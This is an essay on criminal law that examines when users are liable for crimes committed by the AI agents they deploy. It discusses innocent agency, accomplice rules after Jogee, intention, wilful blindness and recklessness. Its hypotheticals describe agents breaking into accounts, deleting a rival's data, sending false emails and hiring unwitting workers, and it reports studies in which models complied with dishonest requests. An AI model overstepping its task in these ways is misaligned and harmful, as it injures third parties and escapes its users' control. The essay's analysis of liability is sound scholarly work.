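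The Model Penal Code requires only that the defendant "causes" the conduct with the culpability specified in the offence, so a reckless seller could be guilty of an offence for which recklessness is enough. Alldridge thinks this is also the better view of the common law. He criticised a 1989 New Zealand bill for covering only defendants who intentionally cause an innocent agent to act, because he found no such restriction in the history of the doctrine and saw no reason why the doctrine should not apply to reckless damage. His view would expose more users to conviction than the Australian wording does, although those users would still need to have been aware of a risk.

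### Whose guilty mind counts

In the ordinary case of an AI agent with a lawful task, the premise about mens rea is the one that fails. In every conviction described above, the person behind the innocent agent knew what was going on. The mother in *Michael* meant the baby to die. If she had honestly believed that the bottle contained medicine, the baby would have died in the same way, but she would not have been a murderer. The doctrine attributes somebody else's act to a person but does not supply the mens rea that the offence requires.

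The agent's apparent awareness that the password was stolen cannot substitute for the user's knowledge. In an example of Alldridge's, Fagin, from *Oliver Twist*, sends out children under the age of criminal responsibility to steal handkerchiefs. If a court attributed both the children's acts and their thoughts to Fagin, it would be imposing vicarious liability, in which one person answers for another's guilt, whereas innocent agency is supposed to combine one person's state of mind with another's acts.

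The doctrine therefore makes little difference to the results for different sellers. If a seller suspected that the agent might break the law, the result depends largely on the offence and on whether the statute requires the defendant to have caused the act intentionally.

A seller's intention can also be general. Fagin does not know in advance whose handkerchief a boy will take. Alldridge notes that supporters of the doctrine would convict Fagin only of thefts he contemplated when he sent the boys out. The test under the Model Penal Code is also the defendant's state of mind when sending out the agent. On this approach, a seller who types "shut down my competitors, I don't care how" might have contemplated a wide range of crimes, including some the seller could not have described. A seller who types "Get my shop to the top of the rankings by Friday" has not obviously contemplated any crime.

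### Alldridge's objections

Alldridge would prefer to abolish the doctrine. In his main argument, he treats crimes of causing a result, such as murder and criminal damage, separately from crimes of conduct, such as rape and theft.

Alldridge considers innocent agency unnecessary for crimes that consist of causing a result. The mother in *Michael* did something intending to kill, and it killed, which is all that murder requires. He says the same about somebody who releases a poisonous snake near an intended victim. On this reasoning, a seller who uses an AI agent to destroy a rival's data has caused the destruction, and a court does not need to ask whether the agent resembles a child or a nurse.

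Alldridge considers the doctrine of innocent agency a fiction when applied to crimes of conduct. Fagin got children to take handkerchiefs and then handled the stolen goods, but he did not take any himself. Convicting him of taking them punishes him for something he did not do because what he did was equally bad. This breaches the principle of legality, under which courts may punish people only for what the law has clearly forbidden. Alldridge thinks the legislature should correct an offence it has worded too narrowly.

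One reply is that most people would see no injustice in calling Fagin a thief, and that a rule this old gives fair warning. Alldridge would instead convict Fagin as an accessory. He would allow this whenever somebody has done what the law forbids, even if that person has a personal excuse such as being a child. This works well enough for Fagin but is difficult to apply to AI. A child who takes a handkerchief has done something wrongful under the law against theft, although the child is excused. That law imposes no duties on software, so it is hard to find a wrongful act by somebody else to which the user could be an accessory. Without innocent agency or a generous reading of the offence's verb, some users who deliberately use an agent to commit a crime of conduct might therefore escape that particular charge.

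A few offences are difficult to commit through another person. *Accomplice Liability* discusses perjury, which only a witness who has taken an oath can commit. If a man tricks a witness into giving false evidence, the witness lacks the guilty mind and the man has not taken an oath. The same problem would arise if a user had an AI agent prepare false documents that misled an honest witness. A prosecutor in England would probably charge the user with perverting the course of justice instead.

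Other offences apply only to certain people, such as public officials. The Australian section does not cover a defendant outside the class, because it applies only if the conduct would have been an offence had the defendant engaged in it. A person who threatens an official into abusing public office therefore cannot be guilty of that offence through the official. Section 2.06(5) of the Model Penal Code, however, allows such a conviction unless it would defeat the purpose of restricting the offence to the class.

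### A user who wanted a different crime

An agent told to commit one crime may also commit another. Suppose the seller tells the agent to win over a rival's customers by lying that the rival's products are unsafe. The agent emails the lies to the customers, but it also breaks into the rival's account and deletes everything in it. The seller is likely to be guilty of an offence involving the lies, but the deletions are harder to attribute to the seller.

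Hallevy's "natural-probable-consequence" model is meant for cases in which an AI system commits an offence nobody ordered. In Hallevy's example, retold by Kingston, a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory wrongly classified a worker as a threat to its task and killed him by pushing him into a machine. Under the model, a programmer or user could be liable if the offence was a natural and probable consequence of how they programmed or used the system.

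The model is based on a rule about human accomplices. In some American states, a person who helps with one crime is also guilty of further crimes that naturally and probably follow from it. Kingston points out that the rule applies only if the accomplice knew that some criminal scheme was under way. It could therefore apply to a seller who ordered the deceptive emails, but it can't justify convicting the original seller, whose request was lawful. It also doesn't clearly fit the factory case, where nobody was planning a crime.

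American states disagree about the rule. The Model Penal Code rejects it. Minnesota's statute makes an accomplice liable for further crimes that were reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of the intended one. Nevada's Supreme Court rejected the rule in 2002 for crimes that require a specific intent, and California's legislature abolished it for murder in 2018. Critics object that it can convict someone of a serious intentional crime for what amounts to carelessness about a companion's behaviour. Defenders answer that a person who joins in one crime has less excuse for not expecting another.

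English judges have had the same argument. In the eighteenth century the judge Michael Foster wrote that if one man advised another to commit a robbery, and the robber killed the victim, the adviser was an accessory to murder because the killing was a probable consequence. *R v Jogee* (Hughes and Toulson, 2016) describes how nineteenth-century judges moved away from this view. In *R v Collison* (1831), two men went out at night to steal apples and one of them badly injured a watchman. The judge told the jury to acquit the other man unless the two had shared a purpose of resisting arrest with extreme violence.

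In 1984 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries and territories, decided in *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* that a person who joined in one crime was guilty of a companion's further crime if they had foreseen it as a possibility and carried on. English courts followed this rule for about thirty years, until the judges in *Jogee* held that it was a mistake. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary (2016), foresight is evidence, sometimes strong evidence, that the accessory intended to assist or encourage the crime, but it is not a substitute for that intention. *The Demise of "Parasitic Accessorial Liability" (2016)* disputes the court's account of the history and regards *Jogee* as law reform by judges, though this does not alter the decision's authority.

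Krook applies an older test, citing *Chan Wing-siu*. If a user's agent goes on to commit a larger crime of the same kind, Krook asks whether the user foresaw that crime as "possible". Since *Jogee*, such foresight is no longer enough to make somebody an accessory in English law. An accessory's intention can still cover several possible crimes, however. In *Maxwell*, a Northern Irish case that Hughes and Toulson discuss, a man guided a car of terrorists to a country inn. He knew that they planned a violent attack but not whether they would use guns or a bomb. He was guilty because the crime they committed was within the range he had intentionally helped with.

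### Whether accomplice rules apply to software

All these cases involved at least two people. An accessory shares the guilt of a principal who has committed an offence. An AI agent cannot commit an offence, so it cannot be a principal. If the seller's agent deletes the listings, the agent has committed no offence that the seller could have encouraged. Hallevy's second model can therefore serve only as an analogy unless a legislature adopts it.

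An AI system also cannot be an accessory when the human is the one who commits the crime. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II and received encouraging replies. Krook accepts that the chatbot could not be an accessory to a crime that Chail went on to commit, although a human friend who sent the same messages could well have been one.

A user whose agent exceeds a criminal instruction can therefore be guilty of the further offence only as a principal. The prosecutor must prove that the user caused the deletions, or did them through the agent, and had the state of mind required for that offence. Proving that the user intended to lie to customers does not meet that requirement, even if it makes the user guilty of a different offence.

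This can leave the user of an AI agent more exposed to criminal liability than someone who employs a human assistant. Suppose the seller asks an assistant to send the lying emails and foresees that the assistant may also wreck the rival's data, but would prefer that it didn't happen. In England the assistant's free choice breaks the chain of causation, and under *Jogee* foresight alone does not make the seller an accessory. An AI agent's choice probably does not break the chain, so a prosecutor could charge the seller directly. If the offence requires only recklessness about the damage, foresight of the risk might be enough. Accomplice law protects people from being blamed too readily for what other adults decide to do, but a court may see no reason to extend that protection to someone who uses an AI agent.

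### When the agent hires people

Krook describes how an agent with a payment card can pay people to do part of the work, hiring them on freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork or on RentAHuman, a site built for agents to hire people. One posting there asked for somebody to hand a man a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona at 19:30. The site is experimental, and some users suspect it is a scam, but it shows how an agent could get physical help from people who know almost nothing about what they are helping with.

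In Krook's example of a deliberate crime, a user tells an AI agent to organise a terrorist attack. The AI divides the plan into errands such as buying fertiliser, buying a backpack, renting storage and getting tickets to a sports event. Krook calls the workers who run these errands innocent agents. Strictly, someone who only buys a backpack has done nothing illegal, so there is no criminal act to attribute to the user. The doctrine would apply to a worker who unknowingly carried the bomb into the stadium. That worker would be in much the same position as the nurse with the poisoned syringe, and the user would be guilty of murder if people died.

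The length of the chain would not help this user. The mother in *Michael* never dealt with the boy who gave the fatal dose, and in a 1665 case a woman's poison reached her estranged husband through one daughter and then another. Using hired workers also avoids the problem with statutes that require the innocent agent to be a person, because the software becomes the means by which the user gets another person to act.

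In another version of the shop case, the seller using the agent is innocent too. The agent hires a freelancer to "recover" the rival's account, which it says belongs to the seller, and the freelancer gets in and deletes the listings. *Accomplice Liability* has a similar example, in which a man sends somebody to fetch a lawn mower from a neighbour's garden by falsely claiming to own it. The man is guilty of theft because he lied in order to get the mower. In the shop case, the agent generates the false message and the seller never sees it. The freelancer makes an honest mistake and the seller plans nothing, so a court may be unable to convict either of them of an offence that requires intention or knowledge.

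If the freelancer knew whose account it was, the freelancer is guilty as a principal, and the absence of a human employer is no defence. The seller's liability then depends on the seller's intent. A seller who had told the agent to find someone willing to break in would be an accessory, since there is now a guilty human principal. The two need not have been in contact, because accessory liability does not require an agreement. A seller who knew nothing of the plan would still not be guilty, even though the freelancer was working for the seller's benefit and with the seller's money.

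Workers may also know only part of the plan. Alldridge discusses an example from the Law Commission's draft criminal code of 1989, in which one person encourages another to trip up a third. The person who does the tripping expects a bruise, but the instigator knows that the victim's bones break easily and wants a broken leg. When the leg breaks, each is guilty according to their own state of mind, so the instigator is guilty of the more serious offence. Alldridge accepts that result but would reach it through ordinary causation. If the agent passed on only the harmless-sounding part of a user's plan, the user could likewise be guilty of a more serious crime than the worker who carried it out.

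Some workers will suspect that something is wrong and decide not to ask. Krook suggests that a "don't ask questions" attitude might establish a guilty mind through wilful ignorance. A worker has more reason to ask when an anonymous account offers a generous fee to carry a sealed bag into a stadium than when the job is to buy a Pepsi.

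## Intention, knowledge and wilful blindness

Most cases will depend on the seller's own state of mind, whether the prosecutor treats the agent as a tool or as an innocent agent. Many serious offences require intention or knowledge, and a seller who expected the agent to work lawfully normally had neither. Cases are harder when the seller suspected something and preferred not to find out.

### Acting in order to bring about a result

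A person directly intends a result if they act in order to bring it about, however unlikely they are to succeed. In an Oxford University Press exercise for law students, a man acts in order to kill a woman and she dies. He intended her death even though he thought his plan would probably fail. Similarly, a seller who tells the agent to delete a rival's listings intends the deletions even if they doubt that the agent can gain access.

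The seller in the shop case wanted to be first in the rankings, which lower prices, better photographs or paid advertising might have achieved. Wanting a result does not mean wanting every method somebody else might use to reach it. The seller may be delighted to find the rival gone the next morning without having intended it the night before.

The Model Penal Code's counterpart to intention is purpose, which can be conditional under section 2.02(6), in the text reproduced by UMKC School of Law. A seller who types "try advertising first, and hack them if that doesn't work" therefore has a purpose to hack, even if the advertising works.

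A defendant acts purposely with respect to a circumstance, such as whether an email is false, if he "believes or hopes" that it exists. Purpose also satisfies a requirement of knowledge, so the Code, read literally, treats a seller who has the agent email customers and hopes the emails will contain lies like one who knows they will. The seller in the shop case, however, did not hope for this.

### Results foreseen as virtually certain

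Sometimes a person does not want a result but realises that their actions are almost certain to cause it. The leading English case is the House of Lords decision in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that Woollin had not wanted to cause death or serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

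The Lords substituted a manslaughter conviction. Where a defendant did not want the result, a jury may find intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant realised this. Lord Steyn said the words "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness.

English judges once accepted much less than foresight of virtual certainty. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman set fire to the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. The Lords upheld her murder conviction by three to two, although the judge had told the jury it was enough that she knew death or serious injury was highly probable. The seller in the shop case foresaw no break-in, but the difference between the two tests could matter to a seller whose agent has broken into somebody's account on seven of its last ten runs. That seller foresees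 another break-in as likely, but not as virtually certain. This might have been enough under the direction in *Hyam*, but after *Woollin* the seller looks reckless and does not appear to have intended the break-in.

The test leaves room for argument about other offences, because Lord Steyn was dealing with murder and noted that "intent" does not necessarily have precisely the same meaning throughout criminal law. It is also unclear whether foreseeing a result as virtually certain amounts to intending it. Lord Steyn wrote that it does, but the Court of Appeal later treated such foresight as something from which a jury may find intention, according to a case summary from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA). On the Court of Appeal's view, a jury could find that a defendant foresaw a result as virtually certain but did not intend it.

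A user is most likely to meet the virtual certainty test when the goal cannot be achieved lawfully. If a seller asks an agent for a competitor's confidential customer list by midnight, and realises that the agent can obtain it only by breaking in, a jury might well find that the seller intended the break-in. The seller could answer that the agent might have refused or failed, but under the Code's rule on conditional purpose that answer would be weak if the seller wanted the agent to break in where it could. Coco reports a related argument in international criminal law, where some scholars would find intent if a commander uses an AI system in surroundings so unlike those of its training that it predictably fails. The commander would have to know that failure was close to inevitable.

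### Knowledge and high probability

The Code's test of knowledge for results is practical certainty, which is close to the English test of virtual certainty, and the seller does not meet it for the same reason. Nor was the seller aware of the relevant circumstances, namely that the agent was in somebody else's account and that its emails were untrue.

Section 2.02(7) makes knowledge easier to prove. When an offence requires knowledge of a particular fact, awareness of a high probability that it exists is enough, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. If a seller buys a file of passwords from a stranger online, thinks they are very probably stolen and gives them to the agent, the Code treats the seller as knowing that they are stolen. A seller who believes that the stranger is a marketplace employee supplying test accounts has a defence, however foolish the belief, although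 a jury may not accept that the seller held it.

The rule is less useful against a user who worries about what the agent might do later. When the seller pressed enter, the agent had not yet found a password or written an email. The break-in was a possible future event, but section 2.02(7) refers to the "existence" of a fact. The Code requires practical certainty for future results. A prosecutor could try to point to an existing fact about the agent, such as a tendency to use other people's passwords. But knowing about that tendency is different from knowing that the agent will use someone's password that night, and it fits more naturally under recklessness.

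### The agent's apparent purpose

The agent itself may appear to have intended everything it did. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay tested how purposeful agents can look. In fifty trials, an agent had to build a web server with a login system in a test environment with missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. When a command failed, the agent rarely just repeated it and usually tried another method. It never switched to a different goal. In a hundred simulated negotiations over software licences, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

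The article points out that courts infer a human defendant's purpose from this kind of persistence and adaptation. Gervais and Nay reject attributing criminal intent to the machine, because a criminal court has to decide whether somebody deserves punishment. On that view, the agent's log in the shop case does not establish a purpose that can be attributed to the seller, for whose benefit the agent was working. Contract law does bind a company to terms its software negotiated, even if nobody at the company read them, but it is mainly concerned with who bears a loss. Gervais and Nay argue that an agent's persistence is relevant to whether the people who deployed it knowingly created an unjustifiable risk.

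The experiments were small, and an AI coding agent designed and ran them with little human direction, so they do not establish how agents behave in general. Even taken at face value, they do not help a prosecutor much, because the agents kept the goals they were given and devised their own methods, including the lies. In the shop case, the crime was likewise part of the method for reaching the seller's goal.

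If the law attributed the agent's apparent purpose to its user, it would also remove the distinctions between levels of culpability, because a seller who wanted the break-in and one who never imagined it may have agents that do the same thing.

### Inferring intent from how a system is set up

Prosecutors rarely have a confession, so they prove intention from what people did, including how they set up a machine. The best example is *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), in which the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago, considered a high-speed trader accused of spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders to buy or sell while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them, usually to move the price.

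Coscia had commissioned two programs. When he wanted to sell, a program placed a small sell order above the market price and then several large buy orders, which made demand seem to be rising. Once the small order was filled, the program cancelled the large ones and did the same in reverse to buy the contracts back more cheaply. A full cycle took about two-thirds of a second, and Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times in ten weeks in 2011, making $1.4 million.

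Coscia argued that his orders were real and that other traders could accept them. His programs cancelled the large orders after a very short time, when somebody began to accept them, or when the small order was complete. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. When asked why the programs treated the two so differently, Coscia had said, "That's just how it was programmed." Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market.

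The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction because the cancellation rules and the trading record together allowed a jury to find that he intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them, even though he used software to place every one. The same court again treated spoofing as fraud in a 2025 case against three former JPMorgan traders, described in Quinn Emanuel's *the white collar appeal seventh circuit holds spoofing is fraud*.

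A prosecutor could use this reasoning against the seller in the shop case, who also set up a system, let it run and benefited. But Coscia chose the method when he asked for decoy orders, and Park wrote rules that produced them. If a trader tells an AI agent only to make money, and the agent discovers spoofing by itself, its trading record may look just like Coscia's even though no person intended to cancel the orders when the agent placed them. If the trader then studies the record, understands how the profits arose and starts the agent again the next day, the inference of intent becomes much stronger for the later trades.

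The seller's settings may contain similar evidence. Just Security compares two American prosecutions of companies whose customers were breaking the law. Staff at the advertising site Backpage edited prostitution adverts to help them pass moderation and coached advertisers on wording, and juries convicted several of its officers. FedEx carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies as it did for any other customer, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. Both cases concerned helping other people commit crimes, but the distinction between tailored and ordinary conduct is useful here too. A seller who gives the agent a list of rivals' usernames and tells it to disguise where its logins come from has tailored it to a break-in, unlike a seller who uses a shopping agent with its standard settings.

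### Wilful blindness

Courts often treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, so a defendant may gain nothing by taking care not to find out.

The leading American definition of wilful blindness comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case available on FindLaw. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a French firm's deep fryer for sale in the United States. It had bought the original in Hong Kong, where the fryer carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not mention that its design was a copy, and the lawyer found none. The French firm did have a patent, but Pentalpha was liable for inducing others to infringe it only if it knew that they were infringing.

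The US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness was enough, and that it requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court took the doctrine from criminal law and meant the test to be narrower than recklessness. It rejected the lower court's standard of "deliberate indifference to a known risk", which required neither a belief in a high probability nor active effort to avoid the truth. Pentalpha still lost, largely because it had withheld information from its own lawyer. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy.

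Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a defendant who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists has knowledge of it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. *Global-Tech* also requires deliberate avoidance, so a defendant who is aware of the high probability and simply carries on is not wilfully blind under that test.

English courts describe wilful blindness differently, as deliberately shutting one's eyes. In a stolen goods case reproduced by the Post Office Horizon Inquiry (2026), the magistrates had asked whether the defendant ought to have known the goods were stolen. The appeal court quashed the conviction because the test is subjective. The magistrates should have asked whether the defendant knew or believed that the goods were stolen, or suspected it and deliberately shut their eyes. *Regina v Griffiths*, a 1974 decision, confirms that a jury may find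 knowledge or belief where a defendant deliberately closed their eyes to the circumstances.

Solicitors Journal's *Wilful blindness* quotes a description of the doctrine as "a conscious decision not to enquire for fear of discovering an inconvenient truth". Lawyers also call it Nelsonian blindness, after the admiral said to have put a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal. Oxford University Press' *Equitable liability of third parties* quotes a civil shipping case in which Lord Clyde required at least a suspicion of a truth that the person does not want to know and refuses to investigate. Suspicion and a refusal to investigate may be easier to prove than the belief in high probability and the deliberate action that the American test requires, so the English test could cover some users whom the American one would not.

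### Four users who did not know

Suppose a seller tells an AI agent "do whatever it takes, don't tell me how", and the agent then commits a break-in. The second half of the message is a deliberate attempt to avoid information, which looks incriminating, but an impatient person who dislikes long reports might write the same words. The prosecutor must also prove that the seller already thought a crime very probable or, in England, at least suspected one. Timing is a further difficulty, because the break-in had not yet happened when the seller sent the message. The words would be much stronger evidence if the seller had asked the agent for the same thing last month and a rival's listings had disappeared overnight.

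A user who switches off the agent's logs also acts deliberately, and more unusually. The reason matters here too, since logs can contain customers' addresses and payment details, and storing them costs money. A seller who disabled them on the day of installation probably suspected nothing. If the seller disabled them an hour after a rival complained of a strange login, a jury could conclude that the seller thought the agent was responsible and wanted to avoid confirming it. That would resemble Pentalpha's decision to keep its lawyer uninformed.

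Suppose instead that the agent's software sends an alert at two in the morning that the agent has signed in to another seller's account. A user who reads and understands the alert knows about the login, so the prosecutor does not need to rely on wilful blindness. The difficult case is a user who sees the first few words, guesses the rest and puts the phone away. An English court could describe this as suspecting the truth and refusing to investigate. Under *Global-Tech*, the defence would call it mere indifference, while the prosecutor would say that putting the phone away was a deliberate action. A user who receives forty harmless alerts a night and has stopped reading them may suspect nothing. What the user learned at two o'clock can only matter for what happens afterwards, such as deletions at three. Even then, the prosecutor would have to show that leaving the agent running was a criminal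 act or omission.

Finally, a user who never looks because nothing seemed wrong is not wilfully blind in either country, even if a careful person might have checked the agent's work. The English magistrates made the mistake of applying that standard when they asked what the defendant ought to have known.

### What vague goals do to honesty

The case of a user who asks not to be told how the agent works raises the factual question of whether people use vague instructions to get dishonest results without asking for them. Nils Köbis and colleagues investigated this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development summarises the results in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

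In the main experiments, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and they were paid more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the number themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
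| Chose whether to train the machine on data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | Around half |
| Set a seven-point scale running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

Cheating was therefore most common where nobody had to ask for it explicitly. In later studies, participants wrote their own instructions for a language model or a human agent, for the die-roll task and a game about reporting income for tax. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

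The researchers also found that human agents complied with 42% of fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, while GPT-4 complied with 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. The pattern also held for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3, although all these models are now old and newer ones may behave differently. The most effective safeguard was a line in the user's prompt that explicitly forbade cheating in that task.

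*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a later theoretical paper, does not repeat these experiments. It cites their findings as evidence that the form of delegation matters, but its own model assumes that people's moral preferences stay fixed during an interaction.

### Prompts as evidence of a state of mind

The experiments weaken any argument by a defendant that someone who wanted a crime would have asked for it. Many participants wanted a dishonest result and were content to set a goal that would produce it, rather than ask for it directly. A jury may therefore reasonably refuse to treat a vague prompt as proof of innocence.

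The experiment does not prove that a user who sets a goal is guilty, either. Its scale put accuracy at one end and profit at the other, so participants could see the trade-off. An instruction such as "Get my shop to the top of the rankings by Friday" offers no such choice. The participants were also misreporting dice for small sums, which is very different from breaking into a stranger's account. And because the researchers compared groups, their results show that goal-setting increases cheating on average, but not which goal-setters meant to cheat.

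Even a strong link between vague prompts and bad intentions might be weak evidence of one defendant's intent, because innocent people also write vague prompts. Suppose, with invented figures, that one seller in ten hopes the agent will cheat, and that 90% of those sellers and 80% of the honest ones write vague prompts. Out of 1,000 sellers, 90 dishonest and 720 honest ones would write vague prompts, so a seller who wrote one has about an 11% chance of being dishonest, barely more than the 10% for sellers overall.

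An unusual phrase can be much more informative. If 20 of the 100 dishonest sellers and 9 of the 900 honest ones add "don't tell me how", the probability that a seller who adds it is dishonest is about 69%. That would justify an investigation but falls well short of the criminal standard of proof.

A line telling the agent to stay within the law is some evidence of good faith, although a cynical user could add it as cover. Its absence proves very little, since people rarely tell a human assistant not to commit crimes. The surrounding messages will often be better evidence of intent than the prompt itself. If the seller had asked the agent that afternoon whether a marketplace can trace who deleted a listing, a jury would be more likely to read "get my shop to the top" as a request to delete listings.

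## Recklessness: knowing of a risk and taking it

A seller who neither wanted nor expected a break-in may still be reckless if they thought beforehand that the agent might do something of the kind. A prosecutor does not have to show that the seller thought a crime was likely, so recklessness is often the most realistic charge against somebody who had doubts about an agent and ran it anyway.

### The American and English tests

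Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code (as reproduced by UMKC School of Law), a person is reckless about an element of an offence if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that it exists or will result from their conduct. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given the purpose of the conduct and what the defendant knew. Some states have changed the wording slightly; the Illinois General Assembly's *720 ILCS 5/4-6*, for example, compares the defendant with a reasonable person instead of a law-abiding one.

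The English test for recklessness comes from *R v G* (2003). Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases* describes how two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to some newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left. They expected the papers to burn out on the concrete, but the fire spread to the shop and caused £1 million of damage. Prosecutors charged them under section 1 of the Criminal Damage Act 1971. According to *Carry on Caldwell*, a note on the case's earlier Court of Appeal stage, the section punishes anyone who damages another person's property without lawful excuse, either intending to damage "any such property" or being reckless about whether it would be damaged.

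The trial judge had to use the test from *R v Caldwell* (1981), under which a person was reckless if they created an obvious risk of damage and either recognised the risk or gave it no thought. The risk only had to be obvious to an ordinary prudent adult, so the jury convicted the boys even though neither had realised that the fire might spread as it did. The House of Lords quashed the convictions and abandoned the *Caldwell* test.

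In *R v BCZ* (2025), the Court of Appeal quoted the test that replaced it. For a circumstance, the defendant must be "aware of a risk that it exists or will exist". For a result, the defendant must be aware of a risk that it will occur. In both cases, taking the risk must also be unreasonable in the circumstances the defendant knows about.

The change from *Caldwell* to *R v G* protects a seller who never thought about hacking. A jury could once have found that seller reckless if an ordinary adult would have seen the danger, but now the seller can be at most negligent.

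### Accepting a foreseen result

German law has no separate level of recklessness. If somebody foresees a result as possible and causes it, German courts treat them either as having intended it or as having been consciously negligent. The relevant form of intention, dolus eventualis (conditional intent), requires the defendant to regard the result as a real possibility and to accept it, at least by being willing to put up with it for the sake of another goal. A defendant who seriously trusts that the result will not happen is only negligent, but a vague hope that things will turn out well is not enough.

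A person can accept a result without wanting it. In a well-known German case of 1955, two men planned to rob an acquaintance and considered choking him unconscious with a leather strap. They realised that this might kill him, so they tried to knock him out with a sandbag instead. When the sandbag burst, they used the strap, and he died. The Federal Court of Justice upheld their murder convictions. The men would much have preferred him to live, but they used the strap knowing that it might kill him.

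Dolus eventualis is narrower than recklessness because it requires the person to accept the possible result. Suppose a seller thinks that the agent might break into an account but is sincerely confident that it won't, because it has behaved well for months. In England the seller is reckless if taking the risk was unreasonable, whereas a German court would probably find only conscious negligence, which is not enough for most property offences. But a German court that finds dolus eventualis can convict of offences that require intention, so a seller who thinks "if it breaks in, so be it" may face more serious charges in Germany than in England.

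International criminal law has a similar dispute. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, but Coco explains that the Red Cross commentary on the war crime of attacking civilians treats recklessness as sufficient. The commentary describes a reckless person as one who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening", which sounds much like dolus eventualis. Coco imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before but, under pressure for results, dismisses the concerns and deploys it. The weapon destroys a school. Under the commentary's approach, the general could be guilty of attacking civilians without having wanted to hit any.

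### Awareness

Both the English and the American tests require actual awareness of the risk. In *BCZ*, a jury convicted a father of child cruelty for pulling his four-year-old son's ear. The judge had not told the jury to consider whether the father was aware that this was likely to cause unnecessary suffering, and nobody had asked him about it in court. The prosecution argued that the jury would inevitably have found that he was aware. The Court of Appeal refused to assume this and quashed the conviction.

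A prosecutor would therefore have to investigate what the seller actually thought about the agent. The seller's messages, earlier incidents, or a warning that the seller read and dismissed may show this. A jury may also disbelieve a seller who denies having noticed something very obvious. The jury is still deciding what the seller noticed, however, and it could accept that the seller was naive.

A person who avoids thinking about a risk may still be liable. In *R v G*, Lord Bingham described deliberately closing one's mind to a risk as readily blameworthy, along with knowingly disregarding it. *R v Sheppard*, an older House of Lords decision on child neglect, went further, covering a parent who was unaware of a risk to a child's health because the parent did not care about it. The parties in *BCZ* agreed that courts must now read *Sheppard* in the light of *R v G*, so *Sheppard* would be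 a weak basis for convicting an indifferent user of an offence other than child neglect.

Warnings from machines may also change how courts judge awareness of a risk. Hörnle, in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, discusses robots that monitor their users and warn them if, for instance, they detect tiredness or alcohol. If somebody ignores such a warning and causes an accident, courts may become more willing to find recklessness or, in Germany, conditional intent. Hörnle wonders how much allowance courts will make for people's dislike of being told what to do by a machine. An AI agent's prompt such as "this account may not be yours, continue?" creates similar evidence of awareness, at least if the user reads it before clicking yes.

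### The size of the risk and the reasons for taking it

The Code requires a "substantial" risk but sets no numerical threshold. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix*, a survey of Australian and other common-law rules, shows that legislatures differ on the degree of risk required. South Australia requires awareness of a substantial risk for certain offences of causing harm. In Tasmania, a person can be responsible for an event they foresee as merely possible, provided an ordinary person would also have foreseen it.

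*R v G* sets no minimum size of risk, so in England a small risk can be enough for recklessness if there was no good reason to take it. Suppose a seller knows there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent will destroy a rival's property, and that ticking a box would remove the danger without affecting the task. The seller leaves the box unticked out of laziness. An English jury could reasonably call that reckless, but an American defendant would argue that the risk was not substantial.

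A good enough reason can justify even a large risk. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Model Penal Code's reporter, who gives the example of a surgeon's operation that is very likely to kill the patient but may still not be reckless if it is the patient's best chance. The comparison does not help most users of agents, because the surgeon's patient bears the risk, gets the benefit and has usually consented. In the shop case, the seller gets the benefit, while the rival and the customers bear the risk without having been asked.

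The jury would consider the particular way the seller used the agent. The seller can reasonably argue that agents do useful work and that any useful tool carries some risk, which is a good argument for using an agent at all. But if a safer setup would have given the seller nearly all the same benefit, that benefit does little to justify the extra risk. For example, moving up a ranking by Friday instead of the following Tuesday would justify very little risk of crime against other businesses.

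English law has not settled whether a risk must be unreasonable to take when it concerns a circumstance rather than a result. In *BCZ* the prosecution argued that this requirement applies only to results, so that awareness of the risk of a circumstance would be enough by itself, whatever the defendant's reason for taking it. The defence disagreed. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal without deciding the point, which had been open since *R v G*.

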